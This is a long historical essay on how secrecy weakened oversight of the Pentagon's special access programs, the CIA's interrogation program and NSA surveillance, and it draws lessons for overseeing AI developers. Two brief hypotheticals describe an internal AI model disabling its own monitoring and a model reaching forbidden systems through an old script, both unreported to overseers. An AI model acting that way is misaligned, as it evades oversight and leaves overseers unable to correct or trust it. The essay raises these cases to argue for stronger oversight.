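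Congress split up the commission in 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and other critics said it had failed to deal with the spread of nuclear technology to more countries. House Democrats stripped the committee of its power in January 1977, and both chambers abolished it that August. Congress still required the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep it informed, but they now had to report to every committee with jurisdiction over their work instead of to the joint committee alone.

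The same could happen to an AI committee without anyone behaving corruptly. Many of the legislators most eager to join would probably care most about staying ahead of China. The staff who understood the models best would often have come from the developers and might hope to return to them.

### Special access programs

The Pentagon was much less forthcoming about its most secret weapons. A special access program is a classified program that restricts who may know about it more tightly than its classification level alone would. The Secretary of Defense or the deputy must approve each one, but the program's manager has ultimate responsibility for the rules on who gets access, according to the New Zealand news site Scoop. Officials may refuse to confirm that the most sensitive programs exist.

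These programs multiplied in the 1980s. According to *Oversight of Special Access Programs Has Increased*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditing office, legislators repeatedly complained from the middle of the decade about the growing number of programs and the Pentagon's refusal to provide information they needed. The Congressional Research Service (1989) summarized the arguments for and against stricter reporting. Supporters distrusted the Pentagon's motives, objected that some members of Congress were being shut out, and wanted an informed debate about the programs' cost. Opponents feared that more reporting would accidentally expose the intelligence agencies' programs and budgets.

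The current rules are a compromise. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Defense Secretary to report on special access programs to the "defense committees" by March 1 each year. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the section, these are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers and the appropriators' defense subcommittees. A new program may not start until the Pentagon has notified these committees and 30 days have passed. The delay gives them time to object, but the program doesn't need their approval, and their main power over it is still control of the budget.

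A large exception lets the Secretary leave information out of a report after determining that including it would harm national security. For these "waived" programs, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to give the missing information, with a justification, only to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. That is at most 12 people, and fewer if anyone holds two of the positions. The Secretary must decide each waiver case by case, but this still lets the head of the organization being overseen choose how many overseers see the details.

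A dozen legislators may still be enough to stop a bad program if they have time, technical help and a reason to be suspicious. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unraveling the Triple Helix of Government Secrecy* (1993) argued that Congress often had none of these, since at most a handful of members knew about some programs until it was too late to turn back. It also blamed Congress for being "unable or unwilling" to dismantle the system.

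The committees themselves made similar complaints. In 1991, the House appropriators reported that the information they received on some programs had got worse since they protested about it the year before. The Senate Armed Services Committee accused the Pentagon of delaying answers to members, denying access to staff and using "umbrella" programs to hide the number of programs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Rocket Redux*, which quotes both committees, mocked the House appropriators for merely expressing concern. The senators, however, threatened to cut off money for special access programs altogether.

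Three decades later, Congress passed another provision on access, section 119a. According to PolicyRisk, it forbids the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to cut off the defense committees from classified programs that the committees could already see when the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022 became law.

### The A-12 and the missing bad news

The Senate committee blamed special access for management failures inside the Pentagon, among other harms, and gave the A-12 as an example. The A-12 was to be a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers. In 1988, the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it for a fixed price in a special access program.

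In April 1990, after a review of the Pentagon's major aircraft programs, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12 was on track. A few weeks later, the two companies building it told the Navy that the aircraft was behind schedule and would cost more than the contract allowed, and that they could not absorb the loss. Cheney cancelled the A-12, which had never flown, on January 7, 1991, complaining that nobody could tell him how much more money it would need.

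A Navy inquiry found that analysts had seen evidence of a large overrun before Cheney testified, but managers had preferred more hopeful estimates, and the bad news didn't reach the top. Cheney therefore gave Congress a wrong answer that he apparently believed. A duty to inform Congress does little good when the official responsible doesn't know the truth.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to secrecy. Many unclassified weapons programs also run late and over budget, and managers everywhere like to pass on good news. But the extra secrecy removed some of the usual safeguards. When a program's managers control who has access, fewer independent engineers and cost analysts review it, and most of the people who know enough to raise the alarm depend on its survival for their careers.

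The same thing could easily happen at an AI company. Suppose a test team finds that an internal model sometimes disables its own monitoring. The team's manager describes this as a rare bug, the head of research reports that monitoring is working well, and the chief executive repeats that to a cleared committee in good faith. The committee could question the chief executive at length without learning about the problem. It would need to talk to the test team or have staff who could read the logs.

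### Timber Wind and unnecessary secrecy

The Pentagon also used special access for a program that probably did not need it. Timber Wind was a project to develop a nuclear-powered rocket engine for missile defense. A small reactor would sit in the upper stage of an interceptor launched from the ground to destroy incoming missiles.

Any plan to fly a nuclear reactor was likely to be unpopular. Besides Timber Wind, the Pentagon began evaluating nuclear engines for offensive missiles. One suggestion for making a test flight safe was to pull out all the reactor's control rods after the payload was released, so that the core would break apart. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that this would violate United Nations guidelines and official US policy.

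Outsiders learned about Timber Wind in 1991, when someone mailed leaked documents about it to Steven Aftergood, who was researching reactor safety at the Federation of American Scientists. He interviewed officials and became convinced that the military was hiding the program mostly to avoid a public controversy, according to FCW's *A career as a secrecy watchdog* (2006). In 1992, the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the extra secrecy was not justified.

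The inspector general's finding supports Aftergood's suspicion but does not prove it, because officials often classify things out of habit or caution. Whatever the motive, the secrecy kept critics out of a debate about missile defense and limited what Congress knew. The Pentagon had given Congress only partial briefings, and the senior staff of the House Armed Services Committee were not on the program's access list.

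The Senate proposed a substantial funding increase for Timber Wind in the same year that its Armed Services Committee threatened to stop funding special access programs. The Federation's sources said the increase was retaliation for the leak. If they were right, some legislators were angrier that the public had found out than that they had not been properly briefed themselves.

The exposure had some effect. FCW credits Aftergood's investigation with leading the Pentagon to tighten its oversight of special access programs and change how it starts and ends them. GAO found that inspectors general and military auditors were examining the programs more, and attributed the Pentagon's reforms to pressure from Congress and other outsiders. But the secrecy continued, and by early 1993 the Federation of American Scientists' *POW/MIA Secrecy* had reported signs of another nuclear rocket project, Lofty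 Thunder, whose existence the Air Force would neither confirm nor deny.

Aftergood later argued that the best remedy for unnecessary secrecy is to have someone other than the original classifier reconsider the decision. His main example is a federal appeals panel that began work in 1996 and consists of officials from the agencies that do most of the classifying. Over its first 16 years or so, it fully declassified 24 percent of the disputed documents it received and partly declassified another 40 percent. The figures cover only documents that someone chose to contest, so they don't measure how much of all classified material is needlessly secret. But they suggest that an AI developer should not be the only judge of what is too sensitive to show its overseers, and that even reviewers from inside the industry might overrule it fairly often. The panel was slow, however, and could review only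 several dozen cases a year, most of them concerning records that were already decades old.

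## The CIA interrogation program and the Senate Intelligence Committee

After the September 11 attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and interrogated some of them brutally. The program is an unusually clear example of how an agency can control what its overseers learn, because Senate staff later read the CIA's internal messages about doing so. Many of these messages appear in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), a summary by the committee's Democratic staff. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans dispute many of its conclusions.

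### Briefings for a few members

On September 17, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the CIA to detain people who posed a serious threat to Americans. The authorization did not mention interrogation. The CIA took custody of its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, in the spring of 2002. On April 18 it told the Senate committee that it had "no current plans to develop a detention facility", although it was already holding Abu Zubaydah in one overseas.

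In August the Justice Department approved ten coercive methods, which the CIA called "enhanced interrogation techniques". They included waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a bound prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. The CIA first described the techniques to members of Congress in early September, about a month after it began using them. It briefed only the leaders of the House committee, Porter Goss, a Republican, and Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat. Two days later, a CIA lawyer deleted from the draft record a sentence saying that the members had questioned whether the techniques would be legal if other countries used them. The CIA briefed the Senate committee's chairman, Bob Graham, and vice chairman, Richard Shelby, on September 27. The only record of that briefing is a one-paragraph CIA memorandum stating that it took place.

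These thin records left room for a bitter dispute in 2009, after the government released the legal memos describing the techniques. Pelosi said that the CIA had discussed the legality of the techniques but had not admitted using them. The Los Angeles Times' *Leaders were told of CIA's methods* reports that Goss, who had since served as CIA director, was "slack-jawed" that members claimed not to have understood that the CIA would really use them. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Goss was writing about techniques the CIA was going to use, not ones it had already used. emptywheel's *Jose Rodriguez CIA Lawyer Removed Sentence about Illegality from Pelosi Goss Briefing* (2014), a timeline on a national security blog, reads both accounts as saying that the CIA presented the techniques as ones for future use, which would mean that it misled even the members it told first.

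Graham went further and said the Senate briefing had not covered the techniques at all, according to emptywheel's *Graham Corroborates Pelosi* (2009). A confidant of Pelosi said she learned about waterboarding in February 2003, which would mean she knew of it long before most of Congress. CIA records obtained by the advocacy group Judicial Watch list briefings for at least 68 members between 2001 and 2007. The list doesn't show what members heard, and it may be unreliable, since Graham said some of the briefings the CIA had listed for him never happened.

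In late 2002 Graham asked for committee staff to visit the prisons and interview interrogators. CIA officials discussed by email how to "get off the hook on the cheap", and put off their next update until Graham had left the committee in January 2003. The CIA briefed the new chairman, Pat Roberts, that February. According to the CIA's memorandum of the meeting, described in emptywheel's *Pat Roberts' "10 Reasons Right Off" Not to Exercise Oversight over Torture* (2010), Roberts immediately offered "ten reasons" not to pursue Graham's idea and agreed to the destruction of interrogation videotapes. Roberts later disputed that he had agreed to the destruction, and the committee has no record of its own to check the memorandum against.

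The Senate Intelligence Committee later traced one CIA briefing to its sources. In July 2004 the CIA told the committee's chairman and vice chairman that a detainee named Janat Gul was linked to a plot to attack the United States before the November election. A CIA lawyer wrote that the "only reason" for telling them was to seek renewed support for the interrogation program. The claim about Gul came from one informant, whom some CIA officers had doubted since March. Interrogators used the program's techniques on Gul for nearly two weeks in August. In October the informant admitted inventing the meeting where he claimed to have learned of the plot. The two senators could not have discovered this from a briefing, because they would have needed the informant's file and the emails of the officers who doubted him.

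By early 2005 the vice chairman, Jay Rockefeller, was pressing for a full investigation. One CIA official wrote that the agency had planned a detailed briefing to "shut Rockefeller up". On the day the committee was to vote on the investigation, Roberts had the CIA's inspector general brief members. The inspector general wrote afterward that Roberts already knew how the vote would go but wanted the Democrats to leave "knowing this is in good hands". The committee did not approve the investigation, and the CIA later refused Rockefeller's request for more than 100 documents.

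The CIA misled or stalled leaders who wanted to know more, but Roberts knew that it was using coercive techniques and still opposed an inquiry. The CIA had misled Roberts too, telling him that the techniques produced information that might have saved lives, a claim its own records did not support. But a chairman who doubted this claim could have had the committee's staff test it. In a November 2005 speech, *Treatment of Detainees*, Rockefeller (2005) partly blamed Congress for being unwilling to investigate.

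### The tapes and the first full briefing

The CIA had videotaped interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and another detainee in 2002. In the fall of 2005, Senator Carl Levin proposed an independent commission on the treatment of detainees. John Rizzo, a senior CIA lawyer, warned colleagues by email that a commission would bring the tapes to light and suggested asking again for permission to destroy them. The Senate rejected Levin's proposal on November 8, and the CIA destroyed the tapes the next day. Officials had discussed destroying them since 2002, ostensibly to protect the officers involved, but the emails show that Levin's proposal made them hurry. The ACLU, which was suing for records about detainees, notes that two federal judges had already ordered the government to identify or search for such material.

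The CIA first told most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee about its interrogation techniques on September 6, 2006, hours before President Bush disclosed the program to the public. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, listed the techniques without describing them, refused to say where the prisons were, and let only two of the committee's staff attend the briefing. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

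Some members objected quickly. Within three weeks, Senator Dianne Feinstein wrote to Hayden that she could not understand why the CIA needed the program. Senator John McCain, who was not on the committee, told the CIA that waterboarding and sleep deprivation were torture. But in March 2007 Hayden told European ambassadors that every member of both intelligence committees knew all about the program, and said, "This is America's program." The CIA also claimed that no member had called for an end to the program in private briefings, and that July the Justice Department used this claim as evidence that the techniques were legal. The CIA was treating its briefings of members as their consent, which some had explicitly refused.

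After more members learned of the program, Congress passed a bill in February 2008 limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. President Bush vetoed the bill, and the House failed to override the veto.

### Six million pages on the CIA's network

The committee's full investigation grew out of a December 2007 *New York Times* report that the CIA had destroyed its interrogation tapes. The CIA claimed it had told the committee about the destruction at a hearing a year earlier, but the transcript shows only that CIA witnesses said the agency did not videotape interrogations. Hayden then let a few committee staff read the cables describing what had been on the tapes. After they reported back, the committee voted 14–1 in March 2009 to examine the whole program.

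Feinstein, who had become the committee's chair, writes in a foreword to the study that the CIA insisted that Senate staff work in a building it leased instead of at the Capitol. By late 2012, a small team had gone through more than six million pages there, using a CIA computer network with separate drives for the agency and the committee. Feinstein later accused the CIA of removing hundreds of pages of documents during the investigation, according to eWeek's *Feinstein Goes Public With CIA's Dirty Practices, Snowden Rolls Eyes*.

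The staff also obtained the "Panetta review", an internal CIA review that the agency had not meant to give them. It included officers' misgivings about how the CIA had treated detainees, and Feinstein said it contradicted the agency's official response to the study. She said the CIA had supplied it among the millions of other pages, while officials told PBS that a fault in the agency's firewall had let it through. According to emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search* (2015), the CIA's inspector general found a flaw in the network's search tool but no evidence that Senate staff had deliberately exploited it before the CIA confronted them. The staff had themselves complained to the CIA in November 2012 that the tool was indexing their work.

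In January 2014 CIA director John Brennan told Feinstein and the committee's vice chairman that agency personnel had searched the committee's computers. When Feinstein made this public in March, Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked them. In July the CIA Office of Inspector General found that five employees, two lawyers and three technicians, had improperly accessed the committee's drive or caused others to do so, and Brennan apologized. He had ordered a halt, but the CIA's security office started its own unauthorized investigation and reviewed Senate staff's emails, according to *CIA director reverses himself on Senate spying* (2014). Based on false information, the agency had also asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges.

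The Justice Department declined to prosecute the CIA employees. A CIA accountability board later concluded that they had not deliberately tried to access confidential Senate material. According to The Verge, the board pointed out that a notice at every login warned users that the CIA might monitor them, and alleged that Senate staff had broken the access agreement by opening restricted documents. That defense is somewhat persuasive if the CIA sincerely suspected a security breach. But it also shows that an organization can watch what its investigators are looking for when they work on its computers. Inspectors reading an AI developer's logs on the developer's machines would face the same problem.

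### What the records showed

The committee learned far more from the CIA's records than from its briefings. Hayden had testified that the CIA held fewer than 100 detainees over the life of the program, but the committee counted at least 119. At least 26 of them had not met the CIA's own standard for detention, and the CIA had used the enhanced techniques on at least 39. Interrogators kept some prisoners awake for up to 180 hours, and one internal record described the waterboarding of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, as "a series of near drownings".

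The committee also checked 20 of the CIA's most prominent claims that the techniques had stopped a plot or led to a terrorist's capture, and found all 20 wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases, information from detainees subjected to the techniques had played no part in the success. In the others, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the detainee had given it before interrogators used the techniques. For one hearing in 2007, the committee listed at least 16 subjects on which Hayden had given inaccurate testimony, including the injury and death of detainees.

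Executive branch officials also had bad information about the program. The Justice Department approved the techniques without independently checking what the CIA told it. CIA records show no agency briefing for Bush on the specific techniques until April 2006, after interrogators had used them on 38 of the 39 detainees. In 2003, the agency's own leaders told its inspector general that they knew little about what happened at the prison that held the most detainees. As with the A-12 aircraft, some of the officials who misinformed Congress may have been misinformed themselves.

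### The objections

The CIA gave the committee a detailed response in June 2013. Brennan wrote in its cover memorandum that the program would not restart while he was director and that enhanced techniques were not an appropriate way to get intelligence. But the response defended many of the agency's claims, including that information from Khalid Sheikh Mohammed about a money transfer had helped lead to the capture of Hambali, a militant suspected of organizing the 2002 Bali bombing. The committee found that another man, in a foreign government's custody, had described the transfer first, but the CIA maintained that its chronology was accurate.

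Brennan later said it was "unknowable" whether the techniques had produced vital intelligence, according to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture Frequently Asked Questions*. That is a reasonable view of whether gentler questioning would have worked, but it does little to justify the CIA's earlier certainty that it would not. In December 2014 the agency published a note admitting errors in its own response, according to *U.S. Senate report on CIA torture*.

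The Republicans' main complaint was that the committee had not interviewed any CIA officers for the study. They had supported the inquiry at first, but withdrew after Attorney General Eric Holder expanded a criminal investigation connected to the program in August 2009, because they expected important witnesses to refuse to talk. According to KEYT, six of the committee's seven Republicans eventually signed a dissent saying they had "no doubt" the program had saved lives. According to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), they also agreed with Brennan's earlier description of the study as a "prosecutor's brief".

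Feinstein replied that the CIA would not compel employees to appear while they faced possible prosecution, and that the staff had used the inspector general's interviews with many of the same people. Possible prosecution explains why the staff began without interviews, but it doesn't explain as well why they finished without them. Holder closed the investigation into the interrogations in August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved the study, 9–6, and 19 months before it voted to release the summary. Interviews might have shown whether officers lied, exaggerated or believed what they said, but would have been less likely to change the detainee count or the dates on which the CIA received particular information.

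### What the committee changed

The study came too late to stop the program. The CIA last used the techniques in November 2007 and held no detainees after April 2008. President Barack Obama banned the techniques by executive order in January 2009, two months before the inquiry began. The committee concluded that the program had effectively ended by 2006 because of press disclosures, foreign governments' reluctance to host prisons, and legal and oversight concerns.

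The CIA's inspector general had also influenced the program earlier, although the agency told him about it only after a detainee died, when it had already held at least 22 people. His office's review in May 2004 identified serious problems, and his recommendation to seek updated legal advice led the CIA to suspend the techniques temporarily. As an insider with access to records and staff, he had achieved more in about a year than the committee's leaders had through briefings, though the CIA soon resumed the techniques.

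The study mainly helped by giving the public a detailed account of the program and strengthening the case for a permanent ban. Feinstein warned in the foreword that a future president could cancel Obama's order. In 2015 Congress wrote the Army manual's interrogation limits into law. The Federation of American Scientists observed that the committee's next report on its own activities contained no critical self-examination.

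The full study has more than 6,700 pages and about 38,000 footnotes, and was still secret in 2018, according to the ACLU. Feinstein chose not to seek its declassification in 2014 because that would have delayed the summary. The summary often cites the secret volumes as evidence on disputed cases, including Hambali's capture. The CIA received a copy of the full study and could check the committee's work, but outside historians and lawyers could not.

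## NSA surveillance, the Gang of Eight and the secret court

While the CIA was briefing a handful of legislators on its interrogations, the White House was giving similar briefings on surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). From 2004, a secret court took over supervision of parts of that surveillance. The court could refuse permission, which the intelligence committees cannot do, but for more than two years its judges relied on a false description of one of the NSA's largest programs.

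### A rule for covert action

The Gang of Eight rule dates from 1980. That April, President Jimmy Carter sent a military team to rescue American hostages in Iran without first telling the intelligence committees, and the mission failed. Most members said they understood the need for secrecy, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, thought the decision showed distrust. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, Bayh suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

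Congress wrote this idea into law the same year. A President who decides that extraordinary circumstances affecting the country's vital interests require it may report a covert action only to the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The President must give reasons for the restriction and normally has to tell these eight members before the operation starts.

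The Gang of Eight cannot veto the operation. They could urge the committees not to refill the CIA fund that pays for such operations, but they would first have to tell the committees about this one. The law's sponsors expected the eight to decide when to tell them, under procedures that each committee would write. The Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in either committee's rules.

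The Gang of Eight rule applies only to covert action, which the law defines as activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Agencies must inform the full intelligence committees about programs that gather intelligence, but in practice the executive branch often briefs only the committees' four leaders about its most sensitive collection programs. These "Gang of Four" briefings have no basis in statute, according to *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012).

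### The wiretapping briefings

In October 2001, President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept international calls and emails of people in the United States whom it suspected of links to al-Qaeda. The NSA did not seek the warrants that a 1978 law normally required. On October 25, officials briefed the four leaders of the intelligence committees.

The White House also told few of its own lawyers about the program. John Yoo, the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about it, wrote the opinions that declared it legal. His supervisor did not know it existed. When other lawyers read the opinions in 2003, they found that Yoo had misdescribed some of the program's activities and ignored a section of the 1978 law that seemed to contradict his argument.

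Senator Jay Rockefeller, by then the Senate committee's vice chairman, attended a briefing on July 17, 2003, and wrote a letter by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities," he wrote in the letter, which emptywheel (2008) reproduced. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that the security restrictions prevented him from consulting staff or counsel. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices.

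Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, days after the *New York Times* revealed the program. According to The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*, Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, replied that Rockefeller had voiced support for the program in briefings and had never used the legislative remedies available. Roberts's argument has some merit, since Representative Peter Hoekstra, who chaired the House committee, said he had once complained to Bush and got a policy changed.

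But most legislative remedies require the help of other legislators, and members said the White House had forbidden them to tell their colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reports that the ban on consulting colleagues and staff seems to rest more on convention than on law. Rockefeller might have been able to defy it, but he would have risked losing access to later briefings.

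The White House also used a briefing to gather support. In March 2004, James Comey, who was acting as attorney general, refused to certify parts of the program as legal. On March 10, White House officials called the Gang of Eight to an emergency meeting and invited nobody from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders had agreed the program should continue. Three of them, Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, denied that there was a consensus. Bush renewed the program without the department's signature and agreed to change it only after Comey and other senior officials prepared to resign. These officials had more influence than the eight legislators because they had read the legal opinions and could withhold a signature the White House wanted.

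After the program became public, Cumming (2006), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, concluded in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed* that it looked like intelligence collection, so briefing only the Gang of Eight appeared to be "inconsistent with the law". Cumming also set out the administration's best arguments, which were that the law tells agencies to protect sensitive sources and methods and that committee leaders had accepted restricted briefings for years. But Congress had only recognized that agencies might hold back sensitive details of a program, not that they might hide the program itself. Hoekstra accused the research service of bias, although Aftergood (2006) noted that Mike DeWine, a Republican senator, read the law the same way as Cumming.

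Democratic Representative Adam Schiff complained that legislators should not have to rely on "the morning paper" to learn about secret programs they were supposed to oversee, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *House Bill Would Open Up Intelligence Oversight*. In March 2006 the Senate committee rejected Rockefeller's proposal for a thorough review of the NSA program. The White House agreed to brief both full committees that May, more than four years after the program began.

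Congress tightened the Gang of Eight rule in 2010. The President must now put the reasons for a restricted briefing in writing. Within 180 days, the President must either give every member of the intelligence committees access to the information or tell them all why it is still too sensitive to share.

### A court that hears one side

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after the Church Committee exposed the NSA's and FBI's domestic spying. The Chief Justice chooses its 11 judges from the federal district courts, and they take turns on duty in Washington for a week at a time. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must usually show a judge probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The target has no lawyer in the proceeding and rarely learns about the order.

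Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge at the time, described how it handles applications in letters to Congress. The Justice Department generally submits a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. One of the court's lawyers checks it, calls the department with questions and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge may be ready to approve the application, or may want more facts, an order that expires sooner or regular reports on how the agency uses its authority. If there is a hearing, a Justice Department lawyer and a witness from the agency attend. After learning of the judge's concerns, the government can amend the application, submit it unchanged or drop it.

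The court looks like a rubber stamp when judged by its final decisions. The yearly figures in the privacy organization EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022* add up to about 36,800 approvals and 12 full or partial refusals from 1979 to 2014. All 12 refusals came in 2003 or later.

Walton objected that these figures count only final applications, after the government has fixed or withdrawn those that a judge would not approve. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of cases. Walton also pointed out that judges refused only five of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps from 2008 to 2012. That comparison is fair, except that criminal defendants have a much better chance of challenging a wiretap afterward.

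Newer statistics support Walton's point. In 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. But the Department of Justice (2026) also gives the courts' own count, which starts from the 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches. Judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely. They therefore changed or denied at least part of 39 percent of the proposed applications, but completely denied only about 1 percent.

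The judges were therefore doing more than the old figures suggested. But neither set of figures shows whether the judges had the right facts, because a judge can examine an application closely and still miss something the agency left out or misunderstood.

### Fifteen thousand unapproved numbers

The court's hardest test was a program that collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said. After the September 11 attacks, the NSA began gathering them on the President's authority alone. On May 24, 2006, the court approved the collection under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Almost none of the calls had anything to do with terrorism, but the government argued that it needed all the records because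 analysts could not know in advance which ones would matter.

In return, the court required analysts to look up a number only if there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was connected to one of the terrorist groups the order covered. An analyst with grounds to suspect a telephone in Yemen, for example, could find the numbers it had called, and then the numbers that those had called.

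But the NSA also had an "alert list" of phone numbers and other identifiers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, a computer compared the list with the incoming records and flagged any matches. In August 2006, the NSA told the court that the list had 3,980 numbers and that all the foreign ones had met the required standard. It included similar descriptions in every later report.

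In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers heard about the list at a briefing with the NSA and asked the agency to confirm how it worked. The department then reported the problem to the court. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list, or 11 percent, had approval under the standard, according to an order by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009). The NSA had been checking unapproved identifiers against the records daily since the court first authorized the program.

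In another violation, 31 analysts searched the records over five days in April 2008 using 2,373 foreign identifiers without first establishing that they met the standard. The analysts did not realize they were searching this database. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software so that analysts had to deliberately turn on access to the records, but two analysts then searched with another 280 unapproved identifiers. In February 2009, while reviewing the whole system, the NSA discovered that a second automated tool had been making forbidden searches since 2006.

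In his March 2 order, Walton concluded that the safeguards had been broken so often that they had "never functioned effectively". He let the NSA keep collecting records but barred it from searching them for intelligence without the court's permission in each case, except to counter an immediate threat to life. He also demanded a full account of the agency's review and a sworn statement from the FBI director on the program's value. The government had so far offered little evidence of that value. It cited 275 NSA reports to the FBI, but only three new preliminary investigations resulting from them.

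This was a real but limited use of the power to halt a program. Walton let the collection continue because the government repeatedly insisted that it was vital to national security, and he was reluctant to overrule that judgment. The NSA reported more violations that spring. In October, Walton renewed the program and allowed trained NSA staff to share search results, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases.

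### Did the NSA lie to the court?

Much of the evidence points to confusion. The NSA lawyer who drafted the 2006 description sent it to colleagues, asking them to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". People who knew how the list worked failed to correct the description. The agency said that its lawyers and technical staff had used the same words to mean different things, and that no single person had understood the whole system. The accidental searches of the records support this account, because the analysts who made them did not know they were breaking a rule. The government also reported the problem within days, which would have been unlikely if it had planned to deceive the court.

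Confusion explains the alert list itself less well. The NSA said some staff had thought the restrictions covered only "archived" records, not newly arrived ones. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because it would let the agency avoid the rule by choosing when to archive the data. The NSA's lawyers had also allowed the use of unapproved identifiers, apparently because the agency used them with data it collected under other authorities. This suggests that the agency habitually treated the court's rules like any others, which is worse than an honest mix-up over terms but does not amount to lying.

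On this evidence, technical misunderstanding explains most of the false reports, and carelessness about the limits the court had set explains why they lasted so long. Neither explanation helps the judges much, because the court, as Walton acknowledged, "must rely heavily on the government" to monitor the program, and a sincere mistake misled it for as long as a lie might have.

The same thing soon happened again. In October 2011, Judge John Bates ruled on an NSA program that used equipment inside the United States to collect foreigners' internet communications. The government had recently told the court that the equipment often could not pick out a single email, so it collected the whole bundle of messages the email traveled in. After the NSA examined a sample of about 50,000 bundles, Bates estimated that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of messages a year that were entirely between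 people in the United States.

Bates wrote that this was the "third instance in less than three years" in which the government had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major program. He found that the NSA's rules for handling the messages violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and gave the government 30 days to fix them or stop. The NSA tightened the rules and Bates approved them in November. The court used its power effectively once it had the facts, but it had been approving the program without them since 2008.

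Some analysts had at least seen the bad news about the A-12 aircraft. An AI company might have nobody who knows that an old script gives an internal model access to forbidden systems. The company's reports to a cleared body would then stay wrong until someone tested the system itself.

### What the public learned in 2013

In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He could not describe the telephone program because it was classified. The Constitution would probably have protected him from prosecution if he had disclosed it on the Senate floor, but he would have broken Senate rules and might have lost his committee seat.

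At an open hearing on March 12, 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false. His office had sent Clapper the question a day earlier and gave him a chance to correct his answer after the hearing, but Clapper let it stand. The other committee members also had access to the truth, but none corrected him in public.

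On June 5, the *Guardian* published a secret court order for telephone records that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. Clapper first said that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He later apologized and said that he had not thought of the telephone program. It is easier to see how a witness could misunderstand a question under pressure than why he would leave the mistake uncorrected for nearly three months after Wyden's office had raised it.

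Even after the leak, Wyden and his colleague Mark Udall were limited in what they could say publicly. In *Wyden Udall Letter on NSA Fact Sheet Inaccuracy*, they complained to the NSA that its public fact sheet on a different surveillance law contained a significant inaccuracy that made Americans' privacy look better protected than it was. They had to identify the inaccurate statement in a classified attachment.

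President Obama defended the surveillance by pointing to approval from all three branches of government. Congress had repeatedly authorized it, he said, and "federal judges are overseeing the entire program". This was true, but the approvals by Congress and the court were weaker than they sounded. Before Congress renewed section 215 in 2011, the Justice Department prepared a classified description of the program for all members, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. The court did not write an opinion explaining why the program was legal until August 2013, more than seven years after first approving it.

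The strongest review came from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch whose five members could read classified documents and publish their conclusions. It began studying the telephone program only after Snowden's leak. Its January 2014 report did not find "a single instance" in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States, according to beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*. The majority also concluded that section 215 did not provide a viable legal basis for the program, and recommended ending it.

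Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. Brand argued that a program could be worth keeping for a future emergency even if it had not yet stopped an attack. Her argument is reasonable for a program that is cheap or harmless, but the NSA had more than 12 years to find a convincing example, and throughout that time the government told the court that the records were vital.

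### The 2015 reforms

In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled in a case brought by the ACLU that section 215 did not authorize the telephone program. Judges on the secret court had approved the same program dozens of times after hearing only from the government. Open argument in the ACLU case put the strongest objections in front of the judges, though they still disagreed, as a lower court had ruled for the government.

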